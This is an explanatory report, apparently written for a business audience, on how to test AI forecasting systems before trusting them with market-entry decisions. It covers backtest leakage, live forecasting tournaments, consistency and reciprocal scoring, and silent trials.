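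Testers can also estimate leakage by comparing the model with a clean one, whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. Suppose the model under test scores 0.12 on questions that resolved before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, where lower is better, while the clean model scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same two sets. The clean model's change of 0.03 can't be leakage, so the tester treats it as the effect of recency. The tested model's score changed by 0.06, and the tester attributes the remaining 0.03 to leakage, which gives a corrected score of 0.15 on the earlier questions. The two models need not be equally good, but recency must affect them in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a much weaker clean model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the leakage looked larger.

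To test these methods, researchers planted leaks. They further trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. A single document with the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern well, except that it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

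The jump test found the planted leak at the right date but overstated its size, giving a jump of 0.052 when the true average inflation was 0.024. Part of the reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so training on them pushed the model towards "no" in general. This made its later forecasts worse and widened the gap.

Zhang and Stadie's tests of commercial models mostly found no significant leakage. Four flagships showed no significant jump at their cutoffs when compared with other companies' models. In a separate comparison with a matched clean model, none of five models that had looked suspicious showed significant leakage. The exception was GPT-5.5, which showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with forecasts that related models had made in real time. Only 60 of the questions fell before that cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign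 of contamination rather than an accusation.

The negative results don't rule out leaks large enough to affect comparisons between AI and the best human forecasters. Depending on the model, these tests could reliably detect only leaks that shifted the Brier score by roughly 0.05 to 0.11, while the debate over whether AI has caught up with those forecasters concerns differences of less than 0.01.

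### Trying to keep the future out

A simpler approach would be to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after the chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on nine models with 470 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The reasoning was that, if the instruction worked, a model would do no better on questions that resolved before its real training cutoff than on those that resolved after it. Instead, there was a 52% gap in Brier scores. If Zhang and Stadie are right, recency could explain some of that gap, so the figure shouldn't be treated as measuring only the failure to follow the instruction.

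Better evidence comes from checking the model's stated reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) breaks each rationale into single factual claims and looks up when each claim first became public. It also reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one moves the prediction, then uses those weights to calculate the share of the reasoning that depends on later information. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, that share was between 1.0% and 5.2% for three models that had only been told the date. On 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, it was at most 0.6%. The models were evidently using some of the later information they had been told to ignore.

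The same paper introduces TimeSPEC, which tries to remove leaks during forecasting. The system searches for evidence and drafts a forecast with reasons. A checker then removes any claim that postdates the chosen day, the system searches again to replace the removed claims, and the checker inspects the new draft. The final forecast may use only the claims that passed. Compared with ordinary date-filtered search, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share from 4.7–13.1% to 0.8–1.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. It also requires several extra rounds of searching and checking for every forecast.

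Zhang and colleagues then tested one model on three harder tasks: ranking stocks, as of 1 December 2019, by their returns over the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic; estimating the salaries in new basketball contracts; and predicting US Supreme Court rulings. Each cell below gives performance, where 1 is perfect, followed by the leaked share of the reasoning.

| Task | Told the date only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
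|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ranking | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Basketball salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Removing leaks barely reduced performance on the court cases, where old precedents and briefs contain most of what a forecaster needs. It reduced performance much more on stocks, where a random ranking would average 0.5 and nobody in December 2019 could have known about the pandemic. Market entry is probably more like stocks, since the fate of new stores depends heavily on what happens after they open. The paper describes the 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved, but this is too generous because 12% of the reasoning still depends on later information.

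A deeper limitation is that TimeSPEC checks only the reasons the model writes down. The model that makes the final forecast still has what it learned in training, so a remembered outcome could raise its probability from 60% to 80% even when every stated reason relies on information from before the forecast date.

The only sure way to keep a model from knowing about later events is to train it only on text written before them. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, each trained from scratch on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. Each training run took about 2,000 hours on A100 chips, which is little compute by industry standards, but the models have only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers a model trained only on text up to 1999, which gives testers more than two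 decades of events it can't have seen, but acknowledges that restricting training data this way reduces performance. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the largest effort so far, with models of up to 4 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens of text. These models approach LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension.

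These models are useful for studying leakage, or for testing whether old news could have predicted stock returns. They are much less useful to the retailer, which wants to know about the system it would put in charge. A leak-free score for a small model trained on data up to 2019 doesn't show how well that system would perform.

### A test case: Bridgewater's forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that the group's AI system matched superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In this system, several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, another agent investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction moves the final probability further from 50%. Stadie also co-wrote both of the leakage papers discussed above.

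On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median forecasts. On an updated set of 602 questions, it scored 0.1099 against 0.1152. Neither difference was statistically significant. The group also showed the system the market's odds on the 76 questions in the first set that came from prediction markets. It scored 0.075 on these questions with the odds, close to the superforecasters' 0.074, and 0.085 without them. More importantly, the headline result is a backtest, since the system made its forecasts after the events and the superforecasters made theirs before.

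The result on a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market is also a backtest, and there the system's score of 0.1258 was worse than the market's 0.1106. The only forecasts made before the outcomes came from a live test in August 2025. Over seven nights, the group ran the system on 250 randomly chosen open markets a night, this time without access to the markets' odds. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, but by the report's own account the difference is too uncertain to count as a win. The live test included no superforecasters, and markets that close within days are a poor guide to a system's judgment about events a year away.

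The group used an AI judge to check the search results for later information. One search about the fashion company Tapestry, limited to July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025 because the page contained a live price display. When the group built the system on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it scored 0.1076 on the market questions, better than the market. The judge then found that 17% of the system's news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and the group dismissed the score as illusory.

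When people checked 502 search records by hand, they found 25 leaks, nine of which the judge had missed. The report estimates that about 1.65% of all search results leaked. To see whether this mattered, the group replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags, and the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166 (these figures leave out the system's final corrections). This is good evidence that the leaks the judge caught did little harm, but much weaker evidence about the ones it missed.

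A few missed leaks could matter because the gap between the system and the superforecasters is so small. A lead of 0.0034 across 498 questions adds up to about 1.7 Brier points. A leaked answer improves the score by 0.25 points on a question the system would otherwise have forecast at 50%, so seven such questions would account for the whole lead. If each leak moved the forecast only halfway to the answer, it would take about nine. The report's conclusion is only that the two are on par, so leaks on this scale would not overturn it. But even a careful backtest can't show which of two forecasters this close is better.

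The report is also inconsistent about the training data cutoff for o3, the OpenAI model underlying the system, giving October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. Both dates are before the first questions resolved, in late July 2024, but the later one leaves a margin of only two months. Overall, the report is good evidence that the system forecasts well, but weak evidence that it equals superforecasters.

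### From events to decisions

Bridgewater's system forecasts whether an event will happen by a given date. A decision also requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the retailer enters Vietnam and what will happen if it doesn't. A backtest can check only one of these two forecasts, because only the outcome of the option the retailer chose is known.

Suppose the retailer has kept 100 old proposals to enter new countries. Its managers approved 20, and ten of those entries succeeded. In a backtest, the AI approves 12 of the 20, including eight of the successes. Its success rate of 67% beats the managers' 50%, although someone who picked 12 of the 20 at random would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The AI also approves 25 of the 80 proposals that the managers rejected, and nobody knows how those would have turned out. Even with a much larger archive, this test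 could support letting the AI veto some of the managers' choices, but not letting it make the choices itself, because it doesn't measure the outcomes of entries that only the AI would have made, which have to be estimated with other methods.

With only 20 results of its own, the retailer may turn to well-known cases from other companies. The American chain Target opened its first Canadian stores in 2013 and announced its withdrawal less than two years later. An AI system asked to advise Target as if it were 2012 will have been trained on many accounts of what went wrong. Cases become famous because the outcome was surprising and many people wrote about it, the two conditions under which Zhang and Stadie found that leakage does the most damage. Removing the company's name may not help, since few other firms fit the description.

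Famous cases are also a poor sample. A chain that entered Portugal, earned an average return and stayed rarely becomes a business-school case. Paleka and colleagues describe a related gap in forecasting questions. Journalists stop writing about a company after it shuts down, so a tester who later builds questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue for the following year, although that would have been a reasonable question beforehand. A test built from published cases would similarly leave out most firms that failed quietly and nearly all the proposals that someone wisely turned down.

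Hindsight also affects how people write a case. An author who knows that a company's stock-control software failed will probably mention the software when describing the original plan, though it may have been one item among two hundred in the real planning documents. The system can then infer which risk to worry about from what the author chose to include, even if every fact in the case is correctly dated. Picking out the important fact is much of strategic judgment, and the author has already done it for the system.

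The retailer can reduce these problems by using its own archive instead of published cases. It should include every proposal from a fixed period, successful or not, and give the system the original board papers rather than a later summary. It should also check whether old figures have since been revised. Paleka and colleagues note that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the figures investors saw at the time. Finally, the retailer should ask the system which countries did well, and discard any case where the system appears to recall the result.

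The remaining test will be small, but it can still help the retailer reject systems. Leaks usually raise a score, so a system that forecasts first-year sales badly in a backtest will probably do no better on live decisions. A system that does well is worth testing on decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

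## Scores from live forecasting

In a live forecasting tournament, AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score these forecasts as the results come in. No training data can contain the winner of next month's election, so a live score can't come from memorised answers. Metaculus (2026), the forecasting site, gives this as a main advantage of FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI forecasters.

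Bots can still copy in a live test by looking up what other people currently expect and submitting that. Metaculus therefore hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. ForecastBench, the other main live test, instead gives forecasters the current market price, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

### How relative scores allow for difficulty

A raw Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were, since anyone can get a near-perfect score on questions with obvious answers. Tournaments deal with this by comparing forecasters' scores on the same question.

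For a yes-or-no question, FutureEval's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b* / *p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the professionals said 80%, the bots said 60%, and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8), or about −29. If the question was easy and both said 99%, the score is zero. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and an average of −1 means about 1% less.

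Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes severely. A team that gives a 1% probability to an event that happens, when its opponents gave 50%, loses 391 points on that question. A team's average over a season can therefore depend heavily on a few surprises.

### Bots against professionals

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answered 99 of these questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period.

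Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with the team of ten Pros, using each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It picked the ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice.

Metaculus has published the bot team's score for each season in which it ran this comparison. Negative scores mean the Pros did better.

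| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 in that report. The first four seasons show no clear trend, and the bots' true level might have been around −15 throughout. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be due to luck.

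These scores reflect a group of developers more than any system the retailer could buy, because the team's members changed between seasons and developers could switch to a newer model halfway through a season. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which keep the same setup all season. The best of these used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort and came 18th of 173. In a separate ranking of Metaculus's own bots, it averaged 11.3 points, while the same model with standard effort averaged 4.6. The reasoning setting is therefore part of the system version, and a vendor should not quote the high-effort score when selling the standard-effort system.

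The retailer also can't get better forecasts just by averaging more systems. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

### Why "not significantly different" is not "equal"

The gap between bots and Pros was not statistically significant in either 2026 season. Luck could easily have produced it, but that doesn't show the two groups forecast equally well. The spring interval ranges from the Pros being almost five points better to the bots being more than two points better.

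The summer result rules out fewer possible gaps than the spring result, even though its estimate was closer to zero and its p-value was very close to 1. The summer figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. A p-value depends on how noisy the test was as well as on the size of the gap, so a p-value near 1 isn't necessarily strong evidence of equality.

To show that the teams are practically equal, someone would have to choose a gap too small to matter, such as two points either way, before seeing the results. The whole interval would then have to fit within that range. The spring interval is more than seven points wide, so it can't fit within a four-point range. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would have needed about 315 shared questions instead of 99 to get an interval that narrow, even if the two teams had tied exactly.

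Averages can also hide a real difference. Metaculus reports that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting only wins would have made the Pros look clearly better, because a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if both groups were equally likely to win each question.

The Pros also did better as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, but these give no evidence that a typical good bot has caught up with a typical Pro.

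### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to humans and bots. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

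Two months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. The post also reports that a Cup has about fifty questions, and that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. With so few questions, one win is weak evidence about who forecasts best.

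The Cup also rewards persistence. Entrants earn more points the longer they stay close to the truth, which suits a machine that can check the news every hour. An entrant who skips most questions will finish low, however good their judgment. Metaculus's synthesis, *AI Forecasting in 2026: What 11 Analyses Say*, reports that one of Metaculus's standard bots came 33rd in the spring Cup when ranked against 1,130 humans, which puts it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half.

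In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches, which is a fair description. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down those successes. He also thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, though he argued the opposite a year earlier.

### Have AI systems matched superforecasters?

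Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from prediction sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, and they more often concern one-off events. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top-ranked AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The p-value for the difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These p-values mean only that the tests did not detect a difference. The institute acknowledged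 that the uncertainty intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so improving machines are being compared with a fixed human baseline. It added that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company pointed out that developers now know how ForecastBench builds its dataset questions and can train for them.

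The age of the human forecasts matters less than the company suggests, because superforecasters have probably not become much better or worse in two years, except by using AI. The harder problem is that the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published in August, works through the calculation for superforecasters. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since the superforecasters answered them, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds the market's average score on all its questions, 0.0769 in August, to get 0.0596. It converts this to an index, 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6, where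 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

The superforecasters' market index on the leaderboard fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, just below Cassi's 76.6, even though the humans had made no new forecasts. The index fell because the pool of questions had become harder, which lowered the index for the same adjusted score. Comparing an April index with an August one would therefore wrongly suggest that human skill had declined.

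Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had been given an unusual mix of questions, and found that correcting for this would change their score by only 0.0006, which supports the institute. But 57 questions from a single day are a small sample, and many of them may depend on the same political and economic events.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the best AI systems are roughly as accurate as superforecasters who work mostly alone, forecast once and have no help from 2026 models. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects that round to repeat the flaw unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

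### Does anyone beat the market price?

The superforecasters and the AI systems both saw a market price for each market question, so Dominus asked whether their forecasts improved on that price. Dominus reported that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price and none reliably beat it.

The test doesn't quite support that statement. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their answers are due, but scores them against the price on the due date. Dominus used the later price for the 527 tests. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the earlier one. So the 442 did worse than a price that was not in their instructions, though some may have looked it up. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 systems scored better than the earlier price, but Dominus did not test how many of them were lucky. It is also unclear whether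 the 527 include models that ForecastBench ran without showing them any price.

The claim that nobody beat the market also depends on a correction for multiple tests. Without it, both Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat even the later price. The best of the 527 entries needs a p-value below about 0.0001 after the correction to count as the only one that beat the market.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is appropriate for Cassi and the superforecasters because others had named them beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi for its high position on the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions, so Cassi's result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

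A more useful comparison in the same analysis comes from ForecastBench's own standard models, which it ran on identical questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, the index rose to 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. A respectable score on market questions can therefore come almost entirely from the price. These models lacked the search tools of the best systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the best systems can forecast without the price.

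Some models evidently do little more than copy the prices they are shown. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment also summarises a *Financial Times* backtest of forecasts about American interest rates, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

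No market quotes the odds that the retailer's Polish stores will succeed, so an AI that depends on market odds may forecast their success much less accurately than its tournament scores suggest. The retailer should look for scores earned without access to those odds. The same problem can arise in the retailer's own tests if the AI's briefing includes the managers' sales forecast. The retailer should then calculate what the AI would have scored by repeating that forecast, and give it credit only for improving on it.

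### What betting profits prove

Some developers say their systems beat the market, which can be very profitable. A co-founder of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, made 6% in about three months on an initial $100,000.

To judge such results, you need to know how many people tried. In a fair game, nobody has better than a 1-in-*k* chance of multiplying their money by *k*, whatever betting system they use. The Preseen founder multiplied his by about 55,000. If 1,000 people without any skill had tried this, the chance of at least one succeeding would be under 2%. If 100,000 had tried, luck alone could have produced one or two winners. Prediction markets have millions of customers, but most of them presumably don't keep staking everything they have won, so this profit is fairly good evidence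 of an edge. FutureSearch's 6% profit is not good evidence of an edge, because an unskilled bettor can have up to a 94% chance of being 6% ahead at some point by accepting a small risk of losing nearly everything.

Even a real edge in betting may have little to do with strategic judgment. A bot can check hundreds of markets a week and bet only where the price looks wrong, but the retailer has to decide about Poland even if it has no special knowledge. When Astral Codex Ten asked the Preseen founder if he could repeat his success, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems had begun competing for the rest. His company's bot did not finish in the top five in the Cup that an AI won in September.

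### What tournaments leave out

Tournament questions are also easier to answer than strategic ones. Most concern the next few weeks or months. For half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the outcome is already fairly clear. Someone has also defined each question precisely enough that a stranger can tell whether the answer was yes.

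A strategist has to identify a risk, such as a Polish landlord breaking a lease, before anyone can forecast it. Good Judgment reports that when it tried using AI to write forecasting questions, the systems assumed data that didn't exist, worded the questions ambiguously and missed the political context that would make them useful. Toby Shevlane, who co-founded the forecasting company Mantic, claims in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. Both have a commercial interest in their conclusions and neither offers a controlled test, so the retailer should run one. It could ask the AI and its managers separately to list the ten questions that matter most for the next entry, then have people judge the lists without knowing who wrote them.

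Tournaments also give no points for finding new options, such as entering Poland through a local franchise partner. Even a good probability may not be enough to act on. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. For the retailer, that includes how its own choice changes the forecast, which is harder to score.

Like backtests, tournaments are still useful for rejecting systems. A system that forecasts badly on clear questions about the next three months is unlikely to forecast well on vague questions about the next five years.

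### Forecasting years ahead

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, but skill can slow the decline. According to the *Hindustan Times*, a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Market entries take longer than 300 days to play out.

Few studies score forecasts over decades, because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined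 faster over time on borders.

This suggests that how far ahead people can forecast depends on the question. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. A question of this kind would be how many working-age people will live in Warsaw in ten years, rather than which clothes they will want to buy. The forecasters were also all human. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists long-range forecasting among the abilities that AI systems have yet to prove.

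In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to estimate long-term risks to humanity. They also answered shorter-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

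A good average can therefore conceal a consistent error in one field, and that error may last. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its example is a summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are a famous set of open problems in mathematics. The retailer should score its AI separately on each kind of question, such as rents, sales and competitors' reactions, because very good rent forecasts could hide years of overoptimism about sales.

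### Scoring before the outcome arrives

The retailer can't wait ten years to learn whether a ten-year forecast was good, so it needs an earlier sign. The three main candidates are results on related short-term questions, agreement with other good forecasters, and logical consistency.

ForecastBench places a new system on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, and on the main one after 50 days. The institute considers the early rankings robust. Dominus cites its finding that, after 50 days, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter for market questions stay there. Rankings this stable are useful for discarding weak systems, but they are a poor way to choose between strong ones. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April only one still did.

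All of these results arrive within months, so they don't show that early success predicts accuracy over years. For market entry, the retailer can use its own history to check whether early sales predict eventual success. Suppose that sales in the first six months beat the plan in ten of its 20 past entries, and that eight of those ten eventually succeeded, compared with two of the other ten. Then forecasts of early sales are worth scoring. If the two groups had succeeded equally often, even perfect forecasts of early sales wouldn't help predict which entries would succeed.

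*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters without outcomes, by rewarding them for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Suppose the retailer asks two separate panels for the probability that its Vietnamese stores will be profitable in 2036. It pays each panelist according to how close they come to the other panel's median. If you expect the other panel to think hard and answer honestly, your best guess at its answer is usually your own best estimate of the truth. On questions whose outcomes could be checked, Karger and colleagues found that people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy.

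That is encouraging, but the method can't correct a mistake that both panels share. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Scoring each group on those questions by its agreement with the other would have rewarded the mistake and penalised more accurate forecasts.

Shared mistakes are especially likely among AI systems built on similar models. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Such close agreement would earn excellent reciprocal scores, but it could mean that all three relied on the same articles. If the retailer uses reciprocal scoring, at least one panel should consist of people who have not seen the AI's answer.

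Consistency checks look for contradictions between a system's own forecasts. Suppose the AI gives the Polish stores a 70% chance of reaching their sales target and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of missing it. Those figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. If the AI were willing to bet at its own odds, you could sell it a bet that pays $1 if the stores reach the target for 70 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if they miss it for 40 cents. You would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened, and the guaranteed profit of 10 cents measures the size of the contradiction. Similar checks catch other contradictions, such as giving a rival a higher chance of entering Poland by 2028 than by 2030.

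Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated such tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and compared the results with Brier scores on resolved questions. Systems that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better, but this is only a correlation across systems. An AI that gives every country a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would still pass the first check. The correlation may also weaken once vendors adjust their systems to pass the checks.

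The retailer can apply the same idea to what an AI does with its forecasts. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents state probabilities and bet on football's World Cup. It reports that 68% would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. It also reports that agents bet against the outcome they considered most likely 24% of the time. This is not always a mistake, because a bet priced at 25% is worth buying if you think the team has a 40% chance, even though the team will probably lose. The company has an interest in finding gaps between agents' forecasts and their bets, and it has not shown that such gaps would appear in other settings. But checking for them takes the retailer very little effort. If the AI gives Portugal better prospects than Poland and then recommends Poland, the retailer can ask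 it to explain before spending any money.

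## Running the AI in parallel with human decision-makers

The retailer can also test the AI on its own market-entry decisions. In shadow operation, the AI receives each live proposal and records what it would do, while the managers decide without seeing its answer. A bad recommendation does no harm because nobody acts on it. As in a live tournament, the AI can't have memorised the outcomes, but here the proposals are also exactly the kind the retailer is thinking of delegating.

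### The procedure

The retailer should set the rules before the first proposal arrives.

1. Fix the system version, and start a new record if any part of it changes.
2. Write down how to judge disagreements. The AI and the managers may both choose Poland but have five stores in mind and fifty, so the rules should state what counts as the same decision, which results matter, when to measure them and who will do it.
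3. Give the AI the information the managers have, on the same day, and keep a copy.
4. Ask for an answer that someone can score later. It should state whether to enter, when and on what scale, and give probabilities for specific results, such as first-year Polish sales above €20 million.
5. Seal and date the answer before the managers decide. The retailer can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and leave it with its auditor.
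6. Keep the answer from the managers, ideally until the whole trial ends, because what they learn from one recommendation can affect their next decision.
7. Log every proposal, including those the AI fails to answer.

The third step is difficult because the manager who writes a board paper often already wants to enter the country, and that enthusiasm may bias the AI's answer. The retailer can ask for two sealed answers, one based only on figures for rents, wages and competitors, and another after the AI has read the paper. If the AI rejects Poland on the figures but approves it after reading the paper, the retailer should find out whether the paper contained an important fact or was just persuasive in tone.

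### What silent trials have caught in medicine

Hospitals call this method a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper about testing AI that examines tissue samples, defines it as running a frozen system on live clinical data in its intended setting, without showing clinicians the predictions. The paper cites a recent review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in Toronto of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. On archived images held back from training, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients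 without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged all 523 scans as needing surgery.

The main problem was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the AUROC rose to about 0.85 after the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs. They had first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model this information raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

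That score did not come from a fair test, because the researchers had used the same patients to find the fault. They retrained the model with those patients included and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored 0.91. The retailer should also run another silent trial on new cases after any repair.

The retailer's AI could easily have a similar fault. If its backtest used rents in euros and the live data gives Polish rents in zlotys, every site in Poland will look about four times as expensive as it is. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a paper on software for running AI models within hospital records systems, describes another fault that silent running can expose. Developers sometimes exclude cases from a backtest for reasons that nobody could have known when the decision was made. The retailer would make this mistake if it left out proposals that later collapsed because a landlord withdrew,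 since a live system has to judge those proposals too.

Other silent trials have found smaller declines. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent run in 2025, in which an AI system searched 884 clinical notes for harmful immune reactions. It performed reasonably well, but less well than on older notes. The paper attributes the decline to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that strong results on past data frequently did not persist in later tests. In one exception, a model's performance remained stable when it ran in real time with its predictions hidden from doctors.

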